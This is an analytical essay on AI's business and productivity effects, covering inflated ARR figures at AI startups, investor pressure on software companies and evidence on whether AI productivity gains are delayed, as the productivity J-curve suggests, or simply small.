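The sales figures for Cursor and Legora are annualised, so they are not what the companies earned in a year. Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, traditionally meant the yearly value of contracts with paying customers. Intel Capital's *Your AI Revenue is Not Recurrent* excludes one-time fees and experimental spending from it. Fortune (2025) reported that startups under pressure to grow quickly have stretched the term. Some project a short period's sales over a full year, and others count signed deals whose customers have not started paying. According to AI Directory's summary of TechCrunch reporting, one investor had seen totals that included such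 deals exceed true ARR by 70%, and one company had counted a year-long free pilot.

Scott Stevenson, who runs the legal AI startup Spellbook, called the use of inflated annual recurring revenue (ARR) a "huge scam", according to *How VCs and founders use inflated ‘ARR’ to crown AI startups* (2026). He competes with companies that announce such figures, though he was writing about AI startups in general.

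Even an accurate annualised figure exceeds the revenue a company has earned over the year when it is growing fast. Suppose a startup sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December. Its annualised revenue in December is $144 million, but it earned $78 million that year. Legora's ARR rose from $100 million to $200 million in just under six months. If the rise was steady, Legora earned about $75 million in that time.

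Comparisons of growth also depend on the starting point. Cherry, a venture capital firm that has invested in Legora, says that Legora reached $100 million of annual recurring revenue in 18 months and that Personio, a fast-growing European software company, took six years. But Legora's 18 months began when it already had $1 million of annual recurring revenue, and it took about three years from its founding in 2023. If Personio's six years also run from its founding, Legora was still about twice as fast, but not four times as fast.

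Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports that Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public, earned $17 billion in revenue in a single quarter. Revenue on that scale shows real demand for AI, but the company's losses are also growing.

### Survivors and subsidies

People hear about the AI-native firms that succeed. In *2M ARR in Ten Days*, Walker, who analyses startup data at the software company Carta, treats the most celebrated growth rates as those of the top 1% of startups. If 1,000 startups organise themselves around AI and ten reach $100 million in sales, someone who studied only those ten would credit their success to a way of organising that the other 990 shared. This mistake is called survivorship bias. But one strong rival can ruin an established firm, however many others fail, so survivorship bias weakens the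 case for copying AI-native firms more than the case for fearing them.

Investors also pay part of startups' costs of competing. Harvey, another legal AI company, has raised more than $1.5 billion since 2022, nearly four times its annualised revenue of $400 million (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). This much funding lets a startup hire salespeople early and charge less than its service costs. An established firm will lose money if it matches the price and may lose customers if it doesn't. The pressure could ease when investors want profits, or last if AI models become cheap enough for startups to cover their costs at these low prices.

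### Customers who stop buying

Chegg, which rented textbooks and sold homework help, is the best-known established company to suffer because its customers turned to AI. Students could get free answers from ChatGPT instead. Cherry reports that the company was once worth $12 billion, that its chief executive publicly blamed AI in 2023, and that its share price had fallen 99% by 2026.

ChatGPT didn't cause the whole fall. Chegg boomed while students were at home during the pandemic, and its shares had already lost about three quarters of their peak value when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But they have since lost more than 90% of what remained.

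Cherry argues that Chegg could have defended itself by using what it knew about each student's mistakes, but never built anything to do so. Chegg did announce CheggMate, a study assistant that used GPT-4, in April 2023. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut about 45% of its staff, a similar share to Block's cut. Neither step brought the customers back, probably because Chegg was charging for something that students could get free elsewhere. AI clearly threatened Chegg's survival, but restructuring probably would not have kept it from losing those customers.

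Software companies face a milder version of the same problem. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had skipped a software purchase because they could build the function with AI. The practice is common, but the survey doesn't measure how much revenue software companies lose to it. If each of those organisations used 100 products and skipped one, total purchases would be about 0.3% lower. Companies that build a tool must also maintain it, and some will probably go back to buying.

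Customers may also cut software spending to pay for AI. Gosher quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks businesses may keep the software they have but "don't necessarily want to buy more". The results of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, are consistent with this. Its revenue grew 11% in the quarter to July 2026, but only 6.4% excluding a recent acquisition, according to Bao in *Salesforce大涨23%引爆SaaS反弹*.

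### Investors

By 9 April 2026, a fund that tracks software shares had fallen more than 27% that year, and an index of companies that sell software by subscription had fallen almost 40%, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). Investors feared that AI products would reduce demand for older software and force down its price. Advisor Perspectives (2026) noted that this risk was far more visible in investors' mood than in the companies' accounts. Gosher gives the example of ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal IT work. Its shares lost 30% in a month, although it was growing by more than 20% a year and had beaten profit forecasts.

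In late August Salesforce's shares rose 23% in one day after it forecast slightly faster growth for the rest of the year. Bao reports that this left them down about 4% for 2026, compared with 43% at their lowest point. Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, called the sell-off a "misguided panic", and White, in *Software Stocks Show Resilience After Volatility in 2026*, described a solid recovery. According to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026), by late November investors were worrying about the AI companies too, after trouble at the chipmaker Nvidia. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* that Salesforce's shares fell sharply again on 2 December because a weak forecast outweighed a strong quarter.

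Share prices reflect investors' forecasts of profit, and forecasts that change this much within a year are poor evidence that established software companies are losing to AI. A falling share price can still hurt a company by making it harder to raise money. The table compares what investors were paying for each dollar of annual sales.

| Company | Value per dollar of annual sales |
|---|---|
| Median listed subscription-software company, March 2026 | $3.50 |
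| ServiceNow, March 2026 | $7 |
| Cursor, at its sale to SpaceX | about $22 |
| Harvey, September 2026 | about $39 |
| Legora, October 2026 | $44 |

The measures of sales differ slightly, and faster growth justifies some of the gap. The price of Cursor is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SpaceX paid in its own highly valued shares. PitchBook (2026), a company that sells data on private investments, called the deal part of a pattern of heavy AI spending with no clear path to matching the leading laboratories.

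Legora raised $550 million by selling about 6% of itself. An older software company with the same sales, valued at $3.50 per dollar of sales, would be worth $700 million, and new investors would own about 44% of it after it raised the same amount. Investors' beliefs can therefore partly come true, because the newcomer can raise money cheaply and spend it on taking customers.

Investor pressure matters most to companies that need outside money. *Pre-AI Startups Face an Existential Portfolio Reckoning* (Walker, 2026) reports a growing fear among private-equity and venture investors that companies founded before AI are at a structural disadvantage. It adds that many of these companies have already transformed themselves, though perhaps not enough to rescue the funds that own them. A startup that raised money at a high valuation in 2021 and is still losing money may have to present itself as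 an AI company to raise more. A profitable company can ignore investors' fear for much longer.

### Boards

Directors can demand change even when customers don't. Peck reports that boards increasingly want chief executives to show a return on their AI spending. Jeff Christian, a recruiter, told her that companies are replacing executives over AI, but he earns money from such replacements and didn't say how many companies he meant. Still, a chief executive who expects to be replaced has a strong reason to restructure, even if the firm might have done well without the change.

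Share prices can add to this pressure. Block's shares had lost 76% in five years before it cut its staff, and they jumped afterwards. Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* argued that the jump gave other chief executives an incentive to cut staff too.

But boards can also push against the change. Peck reports that, according to Slok, companies outside the technology sector are pulling back from AI because they haven't seen a return yet.

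### What protects established firms

Peck reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. This suggests that firms can resist change without quickly failing, since Anthropic would otherwise have less reason to worry about their resistance.

Established firms also have customers and data that a newcomer can't quickly acquire. Cherry describes a financial services company that moved its 4,000 customers to an AI version of its product when their contracts came up for renewal. Those who upgraded now pay double. A procurement company used years of data on parts and prices to build an AI product that earned €5 million in its first six months. Cherry chose these examples from companies it knows, so they don't show how typical such results are.

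Gosher adds that customers' first choice for AI is often the supplier they already have. Even so, many customers didn't fully move to Intercom's AI customer-service agent until it also worked with rival platforms such as Zendesk and charged for each problem it solved. Customer loyalty gave Intercom time to change its product, and Gosher thinks newer competitors could still overtake it.

The Census Bureau finds higher AI adoption among firms with more employees, so big companies are not obviously slower than small ones to start using AI. The adoption figures don't measure how well firms use it.

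Licences and legal liability also slow newcomers. Cherry says an AI-native startup entering finance, healthcare or law can spend years meeting the rules before it sells anything. But Legora signed up more than half of the top 50 American law firms within two years of launching its platform, by selling software to licensed lawyers instead of practising law. Licences protect law firms from startups much better than they protect the firms' older software suppliers.

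### The pressure by industry

| Industry | What has happened | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Homework help | Chegg lost almost all its value | Similar collapses at other sellers of answers |
| AI coding tools | Claude Code took customers from Cursor | The AI laboratories taking over most of the market |
| Business software | Customers built some tools themselves, and shares fell and partly recovered | Customers abandoning their main systems |
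| Law | Law firms and their clients bought AI tools | Clients sending less work to law firms |
| Banking | Some banks delayed major AI changes | AI-native competitors taking their customers |
| Manufacturing and construction | Executives reported small productivity gains | Rivals using AI to undercut firms that don't |

In business software, Gosher thinks the most exposed products are those that mainly help people pass work to each other, because an AI agent can do much of the passing. Systems that hold a company's official records, such as customer or staff data, look safer because AI needs those records too. This is an investor's view, and Insight Partners owns stakes in both kinds of company. Customer renewal data published over the next year or two would test this judgement better than share prices.

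Law firms could lose work to clients that use AI themselves, even if the firms adopt AI too. In-house legal departments made up more than 40% of new customers at Legora, a legal AI company, in the third quarter of 2026. A company whose own lawyers can review a contract in an hour may stop sending it to an outside firm. If that happens on a large scale, law firms will have to change what they sell and how they charge, and those that bill by the hour would probably be affected first. Legora's figures show that clients have the tools, but not whether they are sending less work to law firms.

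Hornby told Peck that banks are holding off on major changes partly because of security and liability. A bank might have to pay, for example, if a rogue AI agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Waiting would be much harder for banks if AI-native competitors were already taking many of their customers.

In physical industries, AI would create strong competitive pressure only if it cut a rival's costs enough for the rival to charge noticeably less. Finance executives in construction reported a gain of only about 0.4% for 2025, and a builder whose competitor gained that much could easily match it by wasting a little less concrete. The gain could be much larger at the best firms and could grow quickly, but a firm in these industries is unlikely to lose many customers because of AI if it keeps its present organisation for another year.

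## Whether early measurement misses the long-run return

ChatGPT is four years old, and most of the evidence on AI's returns covers a shorter period. The large gains from electric motors took about 40 years to appear in American factories. If AI is similar, a small return today is a poor guide to the eventual one, and a firm that waits for proof may start reorganising too late.

The same argument arose over computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle now called Solow's paradox. Productivity growth later rose to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, according to Syverson. One explanation, from *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), is that while firms reorganise around a general-purpose technology, the statistics record the cost of the work but not what it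 creates.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a firm turns 100 units of input, mostly staff time, into 100 units of output, so its productivity is 1.00. It then moves 5 units of staff time from normal work to redesigning its processes around AI. It still pays for 100 units of input but produces only 95 units of output, so its measured productivity falls to 0.95. But the 5 units also produced a way of working that the firm will use for years. Syverson points out that if the same staff had built an office, standard accounting would count the building as output. If accountants treated the redesign the same way, output would still be 100 and productivity 1.00.

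Once the new process is running, 100 units of input produce 108 units of output, so measured productivity rises to 1.08. This is too high because the firm is also using the redesign, which the accounts don't list as an input. If the 5-unit redesign loses a fifth of its value each year and has to earn 10% on its cost, using it costs 5 × (20% + 10%) = 1.5 units a year. True productivity is then 108 / 101.5, or about 1.064.

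| | Before | During the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 95 | 108 |
| Measured input | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| Uncounted output | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Uncounted input | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.064 |

Measured productivity falls by 5% and then rises by nearly 14%, while true productivity stays level and then rises by 6.4%. On a graph, the gap between the two dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

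The firm still has 5 fewer units to sell at first, and its EBIT falls by their full value because the accounts treat the staff time as a running cost. The J-curve therefore shows only that a good investment can have a poor first-year ROI, not that the ROI figure is wrong.

Measured productivity would also have been 0.95 if the redesign had been useless. The 5 units of staff time would then have created nothing, and true productivity would have fallen to 0.95 as well. Nobody can tell from the first year's figures whether the redesign was useful.

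### The formula

Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error in measured TFP growth:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g(I) − g(K))

The symbol Σ means adding up the result for each kind of capital, such as software or computers. For one kind of capital, the terms are:

- **λ/z − 1** is the uncounted investment that accompanies each dollar of counted investment. The price of a unit of capital is z, and λ is its value to the firm once it is installed and working. If each dollar of software needs nine dollars of training and redesign, λ/z is 10 and this term is 9.
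- **zI/Y** is spending on this kind of capital as a share of output. I is the quantity that firms buy in a year and Y is total output.
- **g(I) − g(K)** is the growth rate of that investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock.

Suppose the first term is 9, firms spend 1% of output on software, and that spending grows by 12% a year while the capital stock grows by 3%. The error is 9 × 0.01 × 0.09, so measured growth is about 0.8 percentage points a year too low. If spending growth later slows to 1%, the error is 9 × 0.01 × (−0.02), and measured growth is about 0.2 points too high. When investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however much uncounted investment firms are making. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no error from research and development because, although firms spend a lot on it, that spending has grown steadily for decades.

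Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson can't observe λ, so they estimate it from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets, and the gap is larger at companies with more computers, the economists attribute the extra value to uncounted assets that come with the computers. In the 2021 journal version of their paper, they estimated that counting these assets put American TFP 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

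That is a large correction, but the J-curve doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the 2018 version of the paper, the slowdown is larger in the corrected figures than in the uncorrected ones, because firms had also made a lot of uncounted investment during the boom years.

Using share prices to estimate hidden investment is also risky at the moment. Software shares swung sharply in 2026, and the companies' training and processes can't have changed that much. If investors are overpaying for companies that use AI, the method will count the excess as hidden investment.

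### Firms with nothing hidden

The J-curve applies only to firms that invest. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (*The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, 2026) applied the share-price method to data from 2006 to 2020 on listed companies in five countries. They found that official figures understated annual TFP growth in the United States by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software, and by up to 1.6 points once they added research and organisation capital. The error was much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. Bounfour and colleagues infer that companies there relied on American software and were reluctant to spend much on organisational change.

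Their data are rough. For example, they assumed that each company had its industry's typical ratio of software to size, and they used a Japanese survey to estimate spending on software subscriptions in all five countries. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys avoided some of these problems by using records of what Belgian firms bought from one another, including software, design and training. They also found a J-curve, this time within individual firms, and estimated that such spending earned much higher returns than ordinary inputs.

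These results suggest a check for a manager who believes that the gains are real but hidden. Take the earlier firm with 1,000 employees and $100 million of output. If AI has raised its productivity by 3% but its accounts show no gain, about $3 million of work must have gone into training and redesign that year. At $100,000 per employee, that is 30 people working on it full-time, and the manager should be able to say roughly who they are. A company that bought subscriptions and changed nothing else has made very little uncounted investment, so its flat results probably mean that AI has not raised its productivity.

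### A direct test in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Census Bureau study that found early losses from AI at American manufacturers, tests for a J-curve. Brynjolfsson is a co-author, so this is not a fully independent test of his idea. McElheran and colleagues used data on about 28,500 factories in 2021. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and measured their growth until 2021. The AI they studied inspects products by camera, schedules production or predicts machine failures. About 23% of factories used any of it in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

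McElheran and colleagues estimated the early loss in three ways. Each estimate is the fall in productivity associated with one standard deviation more AI use, holding inputs constant.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Comparing similar factories in 2021 | 1.3% |
| Comparing each firm with itself between 2012 and 2017 | about 2% |
| Using AI expertise as an instrument | 44% |

The 44% estimate is uncertain. McElheran and colleagues compared factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI with all the others. The others used 0.08 standard deviations more AI and had about 6% lower labour productivity. Scaling this up to a full standard deviation of AI use multiplies the productivity gap by 12, along with the effect of any other difference between the two groups. The groups may well differ in other ways, since only 12% of managers named expertise, while many more named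 cost or saw no use for AI. A manager who has looked into AI closely enough to know that the factory lacks the skills may also run a better factory.

McElheran and colleagues checked for this. Among single-factory firms and workshops that make small custom batches, expertise had no detectable effect on AI use, and productivity hardly differed between those with the expertise and those without it. This makes the direction of the result more believable. But the 44% loss applies only to the roughly 3% of factories whose heavier AI use depended on having the expertise, and the researchers don't regard it as typical. A loss of 1% to 2% is more realistic for an ordinary manufacturer.

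The losses were also real, unlike the statistical error in the worked example. AI use lowered profits, reduced staff numbers, left more half-finished goods and increased purchases of robots. McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to disruption, so some of the missing output was lost.

#### Which firms recovered

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8%, sales by 0.5% and sales per worker by 0.3%. The earlier 2% loss was in a slightly different measure of productivity, but an extra 0.3% would not make up for it. The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, so the average for all AI users was probably worse. The study is good evidence that performance turned upwards, but it doesn't show that the typical firm got back to where it started. McElheran and colleagues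 can't date the turning point because they don't know when each firm began using AI.

Age made a large difference. Their estimates imply roughly the following effects of one standard deviation more AI use:

| Age of firm | Productivity effect by 2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3% | +1.1% |
| 10 years | +1% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4% | none |

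These figures come from a single curve fitted to all the firms, so they are least certain for the youngest and oldest. The young firms barely had a dip. The 50-year-old firms lost the most and had no extra growth afterwards, so four years of data show only the downward part of a J-curve, and these firms may or may not have recovered later.

McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the loss at factories at least 25 years old to abandoned management routines. After these factories adopted AI, their front-line staff were less likely to review performance figures or know the production targets. The routines had let workers report problems and share what they knew, and older factories had built up more of that knowledge.

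This complicates the case for restructuring, because the older factories did change how they worked, and some of the practices they dropped had been making them productive. An established firm that rebuilds from the ground up runs the same risk, particularly if it dismisses the people who know why its routines exist. Firms pursuing new products and markets lost less at first, but a strategy of cutting costs and prices gave no detectable protection.

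Results from individual factories may understate what a company gains from AI. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories without AI were about 40% more productive when other factories in the same firm used it. This estimate relies on the same expertise method as the 44% figure, so it deserves the same caution, but a company could plausibly apply what it learns at one site to others.

### What national figures show

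In August 2026, Syverson compared recent growth in American labour productivity with growth in earlier periods. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, gives newer figures.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| 2010s | about 1.5% |
| Mid-2022 to mid-2026 | about 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
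| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |

Syverson calculates that an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year would make GDP per person 7% higher after a decade. But the current growth rate is about the same as the average since 1947, so the slow growth of the 2010s needs explaining at least as much as the recovery does.

The recovery began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out and when AI spending was still small relative to the economy. Syverson thinks AI is unlikely to have started it alone and points to a rise in business formation and job-switching during the pandemic. AI could be contributing to it now.

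If AI has sped up productivity growth, the increase should be largest in the industries that use AI most, such as information, finance and professional services. Syverson compared each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2007–2019 and 2019–2025. Sectors that use more AI improved more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail uses little AI but improved a lot, and excluding it makes the link more than twice as strong. Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is statistically dangerous. Retailers may also have been early to gain from something other than AI that could have helped other sectors too.

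The newest data are inconclusive. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. At corporations outside finance, output per hour rose 5.0% over the year to that quarter, and profit per unit of output rose 18.7%. Gains like these would be expected if companies were starting to earn a return on AI. But the corporate figures cover only one year and include the largest technology companies, and output per hour in manufacturing fell 0.1%.

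Early estimates also change a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated third-quarter growth at 3.6%. In March 2026 it raised its estimate of average annual growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. That revision is more than a quarter as large as the acceleration economists are trying to explain.

### An argument that fits every result

The J-curve is consistent with any of these numbers. It can explain a fall in measured productivity as investment, flat productivity as gains hidden by investment, and a rise as the start of the returns. Syverson writes that even persistently slow growth wouldn't show that AI is having no effect. That is correct, but slow growth isn't evidence of a hidden effect either. He also notes that with earlier technologies the understatement of productivity could last well over a decade, which is longer than most chief executives could ask their shareholders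 to wait.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that if investment in a technology fails to create sizeable intangible assets, it doesn't qualify as a general-purpose technology at that point, which would count against their explanation. Researchers can therefore look for the training, redesign and organisation capital directly, instead of inferring them from a disappointing result. That is why the J-curve argument is helped by the delayed gains that Babina and her co-authors found at firms whose AI specialists built lasting systems. Finance chiefs' perceptions of larger gains than their revenue implied are less helpful, because that gap has other possible causes.

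#### The gains may simply be small

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could profitably affect in that time (about 4.6%) by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14.4%). He then lowered the result to about 0.53% because early experiments had tested tasks that were unusually easy for AI to learn.

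A gain of 0.66% over ten years is about 0.07% a year, a third the size of the March revision and too small to show up in national statistics. If Acemoglu is right, no large return is coming later, and most firms that reorganise expecting one will be disappointed.

But his result depends heavily on its two inputs. He took the cost saving from early experiments, including the study of customer-support agents whose assistant predates ChatGPT. If AI could profitably affect 15% of tasks and save 30% on each, the calculation would give 4.5% over ten years, or about 0.45% a year. Current coding agents make these higher numbers more plausible for software than they were in 2024, though less clearly so for construction or nursing. The calculation also mostly counts cheaper ways of doing existing work, so it would miss much of the benefit of a reorganisation that lets a firm do something new. It is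 best read as an estimate of what AI tools would add to an economy that otherwise stays the same.

#### A threshold instead of a curve

One reader commenting on Syverson's essay argued that Paul David's factory history doesn't support a smooth curve. In the reader's view, owners gained nothing as they gradually invested, then gained a lot once they had replaced the old power system and rebuilt the factory around the new one.

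Driving machines in groups had already brought owners some gains, so "nothing" is too strong. But the reader is right that a threshold differs from a smooth curve. A firm that does half the redesign can expect something like half the benefit if returns rise smoothly, but with a threshold it may have paid half the cost for almost no benefit. Its disappointing results would then not improve with time unless it finished the redesign.

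National data can't show whether firms gain gradually or only after crossing a threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms cross the threshold each year, and each gains nothing until the year it crosses, when it gains 8%. Average productivity would climb smoothly for 20 years, even though each firm's productivity jumped only once. Researchers would have to compare gains across firms instead. A threshold would leave a few firms with large gains and many with almost none, which is close to what surveys have found, but differences in management quality could produce the same pattern.

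#### Better models

Early results can also mislead because AI models improve faster than researchers publish. The BCG trial, for example, tested GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. A firm that got nothing from a 2023 chatbot might gain from a 2026 agent without training staff or changing its processes.

Gains from better models are a reason for firms to wait. They differ from the J-curve, in which the gains come from a firm's own investment and are a reason to start early.

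Fast improvement in AI models also reduces the value of a redesign if a new model soon makes it obsolete. In the worked example, the redesign lost a fifth of its value each year. If it lasted only one year, using it would cost 5 × (100% + 10%) = 5.5 units, and true productivity would be 108 / 105.5, or about 1.02 instead of 1.064. Measured productivity would still jump to 1.08 that year, so managers could easily think the redesign had worked much better than it had.

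### Telling delay from absence

The three explanations predict different things, and researchers could check most of them with data that already exist or soon will.

| Evidence | Gains are delayed | Gains are small | Gains come from better models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms grouped by the year they adopted AI | Each group improves after a similar number of years | No group improves much | All groups improve at about the same time |
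| Firms that spent heavily on training and redesign | They pull ahead after a few years | They do no better, and have paid more | They do little better than other users |
| Time that staff spend on redesign | It falls as output rises | It falls without output rising | It matters little |
| Industries that use AI most | Their lead appears late and then widens | They have little or no lead | Their lead widens soon after major releases |

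Grouping firms by adoption year is probably the most useful of these. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 saw gains in 2026, and firms that adopted it in 2024 see gains in 2027, learning and reorganisation are a likely cause. If both groups improved in 2026, better models are more likely. Researchers would need to include firms that closed or gave up on AI, since leaving them out makes almost any dip look like the start of a recovery. They would also need to know how much each firm had spent on training and redesign before seeing the results, or they might assume afterwards that the successful firms had invested more.

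The finance chiefs whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI's implied gain to rise from 0.6% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026. Their answers for 2026 should be available within months and will allow a smaller check. A figure near 1.8% would support the idea that revenue was catching up, although better models could have the same effect. If they report 0.6% again and now expect 1.8% in 2027, the case that returns are merely delayed will be weaker.
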